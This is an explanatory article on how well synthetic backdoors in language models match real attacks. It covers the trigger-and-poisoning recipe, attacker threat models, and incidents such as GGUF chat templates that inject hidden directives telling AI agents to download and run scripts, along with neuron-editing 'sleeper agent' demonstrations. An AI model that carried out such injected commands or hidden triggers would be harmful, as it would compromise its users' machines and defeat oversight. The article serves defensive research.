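# How closely synthetic backdoors in language models resemble attacks by real adversaries

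## Backdoors, triggers and the attackers who might plant them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone puts into the model during training and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, a topic, a style of writing or a date. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to produce, such as a wrong label, a harmful answer or a command that runs on somebody's computer. On every other input the model should work as it did before, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Some papers call backdoors trojans.

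Almost everything researchers know about backdoors comes from synthetic ones, which they planted themselves to study. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe 19,264 models that the programme trained for testing defences, roughly half of them with a backdoor. They also write that hidden triggers were not yet turning up in the wild. In a real attack, the attacker has their own purpose and the victim has not consented. How far the lessons of synthetic backdoors apply to such an attack depends on the attacker.

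### A simple backdoor and how to measure it

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a backdoor with a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The model works normally on most reviews but answers "negative" whenever the text contains the word "Instance". The word is the trigger, and the forced answer is the target behaviour.

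Write M for the original model, M′ for the tampered one, x for an ordinary input, x + t for the same input with the trigger t inserted, and r for the target behaviour. The attacker wants two things:

- M′(x) ≈ M(x), so the model behaves normally without the trigger
- M′(x + t) = r, so the target behaviour appears with it

Kandpal and colleagues add a requirement that did not apply to attacks on older, single-purpose classifiers. A language model does many jobs, so a backdoor that corrupts its judgement of reviews, for example, must not make its translations worse. The backdoor must also work under any reasonable wording of the request, because the attacker does not know which wording users will choose.

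Two numbers measure success. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. If a tester inserts "Instance" into 500 positive reviews and the model calls 470 of them negative, the attack success rate is 94%. The tester leaves out reviews that were already negative, since a correct answer there would count as a success. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. If the original model got 920 of 1,000 untouched reviews right and the backdoored model gets 915, clean accuracy has fallen only from 92% to 91.5%, and a buyer who runs only this test has no reason to suspect a backdoor. *BadNets* (2017), which introduced backdoors in image classifiers, reported this pattern for traffic signs. Its tampered models matched the ordinary one on clean images closely enough to pass validation, but misread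 more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the trigger was present.

A high attack success rate proves little by itself. A model that calls every review negative scores 100% and has no backdoor at all. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, therefore defines a successful backdoor from both sides. Let V(x) = 1 if an input counts as triggered and V(x) = 0 if it does not. The backdoor is in place with error rates (ε₁, ε₀) if

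- Pr[target behaviour absent | V(x) = 1] ≤ ε₁
- Pr[target behaviour present | V(x) = 0] ≤ ε₀

The attack success rate is then at least 1 − ε₁, and the false trigger rate is at most ε₀. The second bound matters because false triggers can expose the backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports tests on customer-support tickets in which a biblical writing style set off the backdoor at least 97% of the time in all four models, with false triggers on at most 2.5% of inputs. A legal style gave false triggers on 73.5% of inputs in one of the models, so that backdoor would soon be discovered. Even a 2.5% rate would mean 25 false triggers per thousand tickets, which a busy help desk might well notice.

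Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model still behaves normally when an input contains a similar but wrong trigger. It shows how precisely the model has learned which trigger should activate the backdoor.

Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable, because researchers count successes differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study models that type commands into a computer. They run each prompt 32 times and count a success if the target behaviour appears at least once. They reason that a deployed model encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. Under this method, if each run independently has a 5% chance of success, the prompt has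 an 81% chance of being counted as a success.

### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages, and an attacker can usually reach only some of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast corpus that no one reads in full, much of it from the public web. Hu and colleagues used a corpus of 100 billion tokens in their experiments, for models far smaller than commercial ones.

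Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer trains the model on a much smaller set of example requests with good responses. Each example follows a chat template, a fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Contractors often write these examples.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer may train it on more example responses, or on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, so that it learns to give the preferred kind. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at a task.

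Every stage of training changes the same weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. An attacker who plants a backdoor early therefore needs it to survive all the later training, which uses data that somebody else chose.

### The usual research recipe

Most researchers skip the early stages. They start from a finished model and train the backdoor in directly. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, a survey of the field, set out the common procedure, which with the measurement at the end goes like this:

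1. Choose a trigger, typically something rare in normal text, and a target behaviour.
2. Take some examples from a small fine-tuning set, insert the trigger and replace the right answer with the target. These are the poisoned examples. Mix them with the clean ones.
3. Train the model on the mixture.
4. Measure attack success and clean accuracy on examples that the model has not seen.

Training searches for weights that minimise a sum:

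loss(clean examples, correct answers) + loss(poisoned examples, target answers)

The clean term keeps the model's behavior normal, and the poisoned term ties the trigger to the target. Kandpal and colleagues add a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values, so that the model keeps its other skills. This mostly worked, but performance fell on some other tasks, so the result did not fully fit the definition of a backdoor. Most models kept at least 75% of their performance on other tasks.

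Researchers plant backdoors by fine-tuning mainly because it is cheaper than training a model from scratch. Reese and colleagues preferred to train from scratch where they could, but they fine-tuned all their large-language-model test sets because even the smaller models were too expensive to train anew. Fine-tuning is also easy to repeat. Souly and colleagues ran five fine-tuning experiments for each setting while varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Researchers also know which models contain a backdoor and what triggers it, and they need that information to score a detector.

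Kandpal and colleagues also defend the recipe as realistic. They argue that most adversaries lack the resources to train a language model from scratch, so a practical attacker would fine-tune an existing one. This is a good argument about attackers who distribute their own model, but it doesn't apply to those who plant text on the web, because there the victim pays for the pretraining.

### Four attackers

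A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, what the attacker can change, and what the defender can see. Most cases in the literature involve one of four types of attacker.

| Attacker | Access | What they cannot control | Closest research recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who places text on the web | Public pages that a developer may collect | Whether the text enters the training set; the rest of the data; the model's design; the chat template; all later training | Pretraining on a corpus with a tiny share of poisoned documents, then clean fine-tuning and safety training |
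| Contributor to a fine-tuning set | Some of the examples or ratings that a developer buys or gathers | The starting model; other people's examples; quality checks; later safety training | Poisoned examples in a larger clean fine-tuning set, under the developer's normal settings |
| Publisher of tampered weights | The whole model up to its release | Who downloads it, for what job and with what instructions; any further fine-tuning | The usual recipe: direct fine-tuning of a ready-made model |
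| Insider at a developer | Potentially data, code and weights at several stages | Colleagues' reviews; stages that other teams run; tests before release | No standard one; the nearest is a backdoor planted with full knowledge of the pipeline, followed by the developer's remaining training |

Hu and colleagues consider a strictly limited outsider, who can add documents up to 0.1% of the pretraining corpus and do nothing else. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or the mix of clean data, and has never seen the chat template or the instructions that the finished system will run under. To stay within these limits when the poisoned documents imitated conversations, the researchers used 32 public templates and left out the one that the finished model would use.

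Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an adversary might infiltrate these contributors. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than the poisoning of web text. Reese and colleagues describe a publisher who downloads an open model, tampers with it and uploads it again under a similar name. The publisher doesn't need to train the model, because some methods edit a few weights directly. Insiders already have legitimate access, so they don't need to break in as an outside hacker would.

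In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the user's training data and model, as a company might if the user outsourced training to it. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture and the intended task, but not the data or method the user will fine-tune with. A black-box attacker knows even less and may have only public data or a query interface. Someone who publishes tampered weights has complete control of the model at release, but is a grey-box attacker afterwards because they don't know how users will fine-tune it. White-box attacks have the strongest results in the survey, but those results are a poor guide to what an outsider could achieve.

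### Five questions about realism

Whether a backdoor is realistic is too broad a question to settle by experiment, so we split it into five questions that can be answered with evidence. The answers differ by attacker.

1. Can the attacker get in? For the outsider this turns on the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in a final training set. Experiments on poisoned pretraining usually take entry for granted; Hu and colleagues name it as their only assumption. A publisher can upload a model in minutes, and the doubt is whether anyone will use it.

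2. Does the poison survive? Souly and colleagues, who needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, did not test whether it would outlast realistic safety training. Kandpal and colleagues removed their fine-tuned backdoors with as few as 500 steps of further training on ordinary text. It would be rash to assume the same of a backdoor from pretraining. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) makes the general objection: earlier work on survival had simulated poisoning by direct fine-tuning, and learning from scratch may go quite differently.

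3. Does the resulting model behave alike? Two models can share an attack success rate and differ in how they respond to near-triggers, to rewordings and to unrelated tasks. The largest model that Kandpal and colleagues tested, with 6 billion parameters, saw one prompt format during poisoning and still showed the target behaviour more than 90% of the time under each of twelve new ones. Whether a backdoor learned from scattered web prose would spread as readily is a matter for measurement.

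4. Is it equally detectable? When a tampered model descends from a known public one, a defender can compare the two sets of weights, and Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier. Trigger inversion, the search for an input that produces the target behaviour, worked better for them on models trained from scratch. So the planting method can change which detector looks best. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises a further worry, that backdoors from pretraining may run through the model's normal machinery, where detectors that look for abnormal activity would miss them.

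5. Does the trigger reach the model in use? An attacker who wants a model to answer forbidden questions can type the trigger personally. One who wants to harm other users has to get it into their inputs. Hu and colleagues compare a rare string, which the attacker must plant somewhere the model will read, with an ordinary one that turns up by itself, such as a file path containing a particular company's name. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related line between triggers that consist of particular tokens and triggers that consist of a meaning, which a user can supply in any words. Ordinary triggers have a price, though. Reese and colleagues found that common phrases escape notice more easily than random words but also occur in innocent text, where they set off the backdoor when nobody intended it.

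An attack does harm only if the backdoor gets into the model, survives later training and receives its trigger. Researchers usually take at least one of these steps as given when they measure an attack's success rate in the laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider's text has a 10% chance of entering the training set, that the backdoor then has a 50% chance of surviving later training, and that the trigger has a 20% chance of ever reaching the deployed model. A 94% success rate in the laboratory becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.94, or a little under 1%. An attacker who can try often and with little effort may accept that. The backdoor's behaviour and detectability are not part of this calculation, but they matter to the defender, who needs to know whether a tool that works on synthetic backdoors would also work on the attacker's.

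## What recorded incidents show about real attackers

Web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed case of a hostile party planting a backdoor in the weights of a language model that other people used. Reese and colleagues reached the same conclusion. The web and news searches did not cover research preprints or databases of AI incidents, so they could have missed a case recorded only there. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use a planting technique that its researchers announced in November 2026. That statement covers only the one technique, so attackers may have used others.

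Attackers have nonetheless tampered with language model files, interfered with training and flooded the web with propaganda. Some of these incidents look much less like backdoors once we examine exactly what the attacker changed.

### Four tests for a real backdoor

A case has to pass all four of these tests to count.

1. Hostile intent. Somebody set out to harm or exploit people who had not agreed to it. This rules out accidents and research demonstrations.
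2. Action at training time. The attacker changed the training data, the training process or the finished weights before the victim began to use the model. Editing the weights directly counts, because the victim ends up with the same thing, a model whose weights somebody has altered.
3. A conditional trigger. A model that misbehaves all the time is merely a bad model.
4. Behaviour stored in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates the weights from the code that turns them into output, and treats tampering with the code as ordinary malware. To tell the two apart, a tester can load the same weights with clean code and a clean chat template. If the behaviour disappears, the weights did not hold it.

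Anyone who has the model can look for a trigger and check whether the behaviour is in the weights. It is harder to establish what somebody did during training and why, because the evidence usually has to come from logs, an investigation or a confession. A real backdoor might therefore be mistaken for an unexplained fault for years.

Most research on synthetic backdoors depends on the fourth test. Whether a backdoor survives further training and whether a detector can find traces of it inside the model are questions about weights, so they don't arise for an attack in a separate script.

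### Malware in model files

Most of the recorded incidents closest to a language model backdoor involved models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. In 2024 the security company JFrog found roughly a hundred models there with malicious functions, some of which could run code on a victim's machine. JFrog set up a decoy computer to learn what the operators wanted, but it received no commands during the one day the connection lasted, according to a BleepingComputer article reposted on SoylentNews. The people behind those models may have been criminals, or researchers testing the site's defences.

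The motive was clearer in other cases. Later in 2024 another security company, Protect AI, reported more than 3,000 malicious files on the site. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024), a digest of a Forbes report, describes a model falsely presented as coming from the genetic-testing company 23andMe. The model contained code that searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service, and users downloaded it thousands of times before anyone spotted it.

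In May 2026, a page on Hugging Face imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a real model that finds personal information in text. The page included instructions to run a script, which fetched a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but that the count was probably inflated to make the page look trustworthy.

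The harmful code in such files is stored alongside the weights, and it would do the same damage if the weights were random numbers. News reports sometimes still call the files backdoors because they give attackers access to the user's computer.

Two attacks that came to light in November 2026 are much closer to a backdoor, because they work through what the model says or does. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file holds the model's weights and its chat template, a small program that assembles the text the model reads before each reply. Someone who alters the template can add instructions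 to a conversation without the user seeing them.

An account named timdedid published three of the models. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system directive that told any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the phrase as "What is", one of the most common ways to begin a question. A user could hardly distinguish such a model from one with a backdoor in its weights, since both work normally until the trigger appears. But here the trigger is in a few lines of readable text, and deleting them removes the backdoor. The intent is not quite certain, because the contents of the script remain unknown, as the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) notes.

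There was no such doubt about the other account, Mir2k. The attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of two model files, past the point where the software stops reading. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. On 26 November the attacker rewrote the templates so that the model would begin every reply with a command that unpacked the trojan if the user ran it. This change activated the attack, without a conditional trigger. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the trojan on their disks but saw no command.

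Düzgün reports more than 2,400 victims in the headline but acknowledges in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A download did no harm until a user or an agent ran something. The whole account comes from one researcher, who also offers a free tool for finding such files, and the news reports repeat that account. Hugging Face's response gives it some support. The Hong Kong reporter 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the site had taken down all five models by 29 November, when downloads stood at 2,807.

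A laboratory demonstration preceded the real template attack by sixteen months and resembled it closely. Düzgün credits the company Pillar Security with showing hidden instructions in GGUF chat templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues with measuring the attack on 18 models, including versions with a dormant trigger phrase. The resemblance is encouraging for anyone who studies synthetic attacks, though it is a single example and concerns templates.

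### Incidents closer to training

Four other incidents involve what a model learned, or may have learned, from its data.

The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws more often when the prompt named subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. A backdoor triggered by a topic would look much like this, and the behaviour is probably in the weights, but nobody has shown that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike suggested that it was a side effect of training the model to follow political rules, which may have taught it to link these subjects with bad output in general. The size of the effect also fits this explanation, because flaws became only moderately more common, whereas planted backdoors in the laboratory often work on more than 90% of triggered inputs. The flawed code would affect groups that the Chinese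 government opposes, which suggests a possible motive but doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The sabotage disrupted the work, but ByteDance did not describe any hidden behaviour or trigger. The case does show that even a junior insider can reach a training run.

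The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims, many of them false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots repeated some of these claims. The claims may have entered the training data, or the chatbots may have found them by searching the web while answering, as many chatbots do. A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking the same questions with search on and off, and by including claims that first appeared after the training data ended. If a model repeats a falsehood only when search is on, the falsehood came from the search results rather than the model's weights. Even a falsehood learned in training would not be a backdoor unless some condition triggered it.

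The oldest of the four incidents involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Within a day of its launch on Twitter in 2016, users had got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it down and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the messages simply repeated what users had told it to say, which requires no learning. Anything Tay did learn was visible to everyone, without a trigger.

### Demonstrations

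Researchers created many of the backdoors that make the news as demonstrations. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. She first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, drawing on The Register, reports that ten poisoned examples were enough, that the work cost under 100 dollars and took about an hour, and that larger models were easier to compromise.

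The experiment was not carried out with hostile intent, and it may not have involved a trigger. Digital Trends mentions no condition that sets off the vulnerable code. The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* mentions hidden behaviours that activate only under specific conditions, but only when describing the technique in general. A trigger matters because a model that writes vulnerable code for everybody is fairly easy to catch, since any customer who reviews its code will find the flaw sooner or later.

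Her costs are those of an attacker who publishes tampered weights, and they leave out the work of persuading anyone to use the model.

Others have built similar models with an explicit trigger. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a coding model that its maker trained in early 2025 to insert malicious code into some of its output. The training took half an hour and used fewer than 100 examples. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the trigger is the codebase that a file comes from, so a user working on that codebase would set it off unknowingly.

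Microsoft's November 2026 technique, Lazarus, needs no training examples. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make a capable agent carry an attacker's payload. The researchers chose neurons that are rarely active and changed them to recognise a trigger and make the model output a command. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that, according to Microsoft, an AI coding agent "discovered most of this threat autonomously". If so, an attacker may not need much expertise. The attacker does need permission to change the stored weights, which a stolen account or a compromised development system could provide.

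The table applies the four tests to the incidents and to two of the demonstrations.

| Case | Hostile intent | Action at training time | Conditional trigger | Behaviour in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes, by some users | Unclear; users acted after its release | No | Unclear |
| Malware packaged with models, 2024 to May 2026 | Clear in some cases, unclear for JFrog's hundred models | No | No | No |
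| Mir2k models, November 2026 | Yes | No | No | No; template and hidden program |
| timdedid models, November 2026 | Very probably | No | Yes, a common phrase | No; template |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Yes, according to the company | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Pravda network | Yes, to spread propaganda | Possible | No | Unproven; retrieval may explain it |
| DeepSeek-R1's weaker code | No evidence | No evidence of a hostile act | Yes, political subjects | Probably |
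| Paxton-Fear's model, July 2026 | No, a demonstration | Yes | None described | Yes |
| Microsoft's Lazarus, November 2026 | No, a demonstration | Yes, direct editing | Yes | Yes |

Lazarus comes closest to a real backdoor attack and lacks only a hostile author. Among the real attacks, the timdedid models have a trigger and the ByteDance sabotage reached the training process, but no known attacker has combined a trigger with access to training.

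### What the attackers wanted and how they worked

The people who put malicious models on Hugging Face mostly wanted things they could sell or spend, such as passwords, cryptocurrency and access to cloud computers. To get them, they needed to run their own program on somebody else's machine. Much of the research on backdoors studies other target behaviours, such as mislabelling a review or answering a forbidden question. This slim evidence suggests that experiments like those of Hu and colleagues, where the model issues commands to a computer, study behaviour closer to what criminals want.

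These attackers put more effort into attracting users than into altering models. They borrowed the names of well-known companies, copied a genuine description almost word for word and offered "uncensored" versions of popular models. Some used no model at all. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a November 2026 campaign in which JFrog counted at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages that directed visitors to password-stealing software disguised as tools for the game Roblox. The attackers used Hugging Face for its many visitors and good reputation.

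Control may explain better than cost why none of these attackers used the weights. Cost is not a convincing reason if Paxton-Fear's figures are right. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing service, so the attackers could replace the harmful program without changing the page. Mir2k could wait for downloads to build up before switching on the template. By contrast, an attacker cannot change how weights behave once a user has downloaded them. A template also needs no training, and its author can read exactly what it will do.

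That preference could change as defences improve. Düzgün's tool inspects templates and looks for hidden data without running the model, and it can rebuild a clean file with the weights unchanged. A backdoor in the weights would survive this cleaning. If such scanners become routine, attackers who now write templates will have a reason to try fine-tuning.

This evidence comes from a handful of campaigns, of the kind that gets caught. Companies that scan for malware mostly report malware. Thieves who need thousands of downloads have to advertise, which makes them easy to find, whereas an intelligence service interested in one ministry would have no reason to offer the public an uncensored chatbot. Nearly all the detailed cases also involve someone who publishes files, so they don't show how a dishonest contractor would poison a fine-tuning set, or whether anyone has tried. Practitioners' own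 reports of attacks are a separate source of evidence, with different weaknesses.

### What an absence of confirmed cases shows

Suppose that attackers have planted N backdoors and that each has the same chance d of being found and publicly confirmed. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that no confirmed case exists is

Pr(no confirmed case) = (1 − d)^N

With 20 backdoors and a 5% chance for each, this is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows either. The result is that twenty real backdoors could exist and the public record would still be empty more than a third of the time. Other inputs, equally invented, give very different answers:

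| Chance of confirming each backdoor | 5 planted | 20 planted | 100 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | practically 0% |

The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that attackers have planted no backdoors, though it is far from proof. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that attackers had planted none or twenty, with a 5% chance of confirmation for each. The chance of seeing no confirmed cases would be 100% if there were none and about 36% if there were twenty. This person should therefore raise their probability that there are none from 50% to about 74% (1 ÷ 1.36).

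The conclusion depends heavily on d, the probability that someone examines the model, finds the behaviour, establishes that it was deliberate and publishes the finding. If the chances of these four steps were 50%, 40%, 50% and 50%, d would be 5%. The chance of publication would be lower if a company found the backdoor in its own product, because it might prefer to fix it quietly.

Current detection methods give little reason to assume a high value. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's memorised text and internal activity. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check proprietary models from outside, and it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Reliably detecting edits like those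 of Lazarus requires comparing the weights with the originals, according to Help Net Security. Microsoft also suggests that AI agents could audit weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, objected in ITPro that Microsoft had published neither operational detection rates nor false-alarm rates for such audits. Without these rates, nobody can replace the 5% with a measured number.

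The formula also assumes that backdoors are discovered independently of one another, which may be badly wrong. If all twenty evade today's tools for the same reason, they will probably all stay hidden until somebody invents a better tool. If there was a 5% chance that such a tool had already appeared and exposed them all, the chance of an empty record would be 95% instead of 36%, even though each backdoor still had a 5% chance of discovery.

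The absence of recorded cases is much stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. A crude backdoor in a popular model, with a common trigger and an obvious payload, has many chances to be discovered. If criminals had planted dozens of those, somebody would probably have caught one by now. But a single backdoor aimed at one organisation, with a trigger that nobody else will ever type, could exist without appearing in any record.

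## Surveys of practitioners and of the assumptions in research papers

A company can be open to attack for years before anyone attacks it, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of how many companies are exposed. Asking the people who build AI systems is more direct. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 of these people about who could access their data and models, and compared the answers with what research papers assume an attacker can do. They concluded that the situations in the papers do occur in practice, but that the papers often assume the attacker can do more than is realistic.

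### The 2023 survey

The researchers recruited respondents between 21 April and 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online communities for AI engineers. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. Anyone who worked on several projects answered for one of them. About half of the respondents had models in production, and a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees.

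The researchers listed what each attack requires so that they could match the answers to threat models. In their scheme, a backdoor attacker has to alter the training data and later submit an input containing the trigger. The questionnaire therefore asked whether third parties could access the training data and whether they could submit inputs to the finished model. A system fitted the backdoor threat model if third parties could do both.

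Of the respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. Only 4.7%, or about 13 people, gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs.

A closed dataset can still contain material from public sources. Among respondents whose training data was closed, 47.1% took none of it from public sources, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from them, and a tenth took over three quarters. An attacker can get text into such a dataset by planting it on a public page before a company copies it, without breaking into the company's servers.

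Grosse and colleagues therefore used the share of training data from public sources as a stand-in for the share an outsider could alter. They took the research side of the comparison from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a literature survey that covers 32 backdoor papers.

| Share of training data | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Respondents who took this share from public sources |
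|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.3% |
| Less than 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 20 | Less than 10.7% |
| More than 30% | 0 | Less than 30.3% |

Another 20.7% of respondents did not answer. The last two figures in the right-hand column are upper estimates, because the questionnaire's ranges did not match those of the papers. Based on these figures, most of the papers studied the situation that was least common in practice.

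The survey also found that third-party models give attackers a much wider opening. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models trained by someone else, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker who publishes tampered weights can reach these companies without touching their data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied this route. But the 48.1% figure does not show how many companies would download a model from an unknown account, and a company that only uses models from well-known developers is much harder to reach this way.

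### Problems with the comparison

The survey overstates the danger by using the share of public data to measure what an attacker can alter. If a company takes 30% of its data from Wikipedia, an attacker can alter less than 30% of its data that way, since nobody can rewrite all those articles unnoticed.

The questionnaire's answer options also jump from 10–15% to 25–50%, so a respondent with 20% public data had no option to choose. This gap covers half of the 10–30% range, which may partly explain why that range appears rare.

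The comparison should also include companies above the attack's range. An attack is possible only where an attacker can alter at least the share of data it needs, so the relevant number is the proportion of companies at or above that threshold. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that an attack needing 5% of the data might apply to 20.4% of respondents if one counts only the matching range, but to 40.6% if one counts everybody at or above the threshold. By the same reasoning, a company with 60% public data is exposed to an attack that needs 20%. The mismatch with the research papers is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

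The 4.7% figure is probably too low for backdoors in language models. It is based on the assumption that the attacker must submit the trigger, but ordinary users can set off some backdoors unknowingly. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about, which would leave out an undetected dishonest contractor or stolen password. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be higher.

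The sample also has weaknesses. Seventy of the 271 respondents left part of the questionnaire blank, and most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The researchers give a margin of error of around 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited respondents through personal networks and online groups. They also asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack and how easily they could judge the quality of their training data. The answers were too uninformative to use, so the survey does not measure how much poisoned data a company's checks would catch.

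The survey's most serious limitation for language models is that it mostly covered other systems. Over half of the respondents described inputs with between 10 and 1,000 features, which suggests spreadsheet data more than chatbot conversations. The recruiters excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, but even the most experienced language model developers pretrain on web text.

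The 32 papers came mainly from computer vision, and their ranges are too coarse for pretraining. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, "less than 10%" could mean anything from one document to nearly 10 billion tokens. Percentages were a doubtful measure even for images. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that an attack's success could depend strongly on the size of the dataset at a fixed poisoning percentage. For language models, where 250 poisoned documents have since been enough to plant a backdoor, a count of documents is more informative.

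### Surveys since 2023

More recent surveys mostly ask companies whether they have been attacked. The most striking result comes from IO (2025), which sells security compliance software and announced that one in four organisations had suffered AI data poisoning. The polling company Censuswide carried out the survey, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). Sims, in Security Matters magazine, reports that the sample was 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US, and that the exact figure was 26% in the past year.

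Taken literally, that is about 780 victims in the sample. Poisoning includes much more than backdoors, so the result doesn't directly contradict the lack of confirmed backdoor cases, but it is hard to believe. An organisation would know it had been poisoned only if it had traced a fault in a model it trained to data that somebody had deliberately tampered with. It seems unlikely that a quarter of organisations have done this. Some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots that repeated false information, or of unconfirmed suspicions. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 86% of respondents to the same survey said they were prepared for data poisoning, but this also measures confidence, not tested defences.

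Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. Of these, 29% reported an attack on the infrastructure of their generative AI applications in the previous 12 months, and 32% reported one that worked through an application's prompts. Neither figure shows how many of these attacks tampered with a model's training.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting on the security of government software supply chains. Participants said that public models could be vulnerable even if they had been downloaded millions of times, and complained that the training data was not public. They saw value in an inventory of what went into each model, like the component lists that some software suppliers provide.

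These results don't replace the access figures from 2023. Researchers could usefully update those figures by asking companies which models they download and from whom, who writes their fine-tuning examples, and what checks they run on both.

### Disputed assumptions in the research

Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and criticised many of the threat models as unrealistic. Grosse co-wrote both this review and the practitioner survey, so their conclusions are not independent. Some attackers in the literature control almost the entire training set, which the reviewers say makes success unsurprising. Other attackers know in advance exactly which inputs the model will receive. Most backdoor experiments also deliver the trigger nearly unaltered, whereas a camera would capture a physical trigger from different angles and in different light. Similarly, users may reword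 a text trigger, or software may cut part of it out.

These choices can greatly affect the results. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated four attacks on image classifiers and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Some attacks worked much less often against a more typical victim, even though the attackers had the same powers. A backdoor attack that worked 69% of the time in conditions close to the original experiment worked as little as 18% of the time on a more widely used type of network. The success rates of two attacks without triggers fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19% when the victim's training included routine variations of the images, such as flips and crops.

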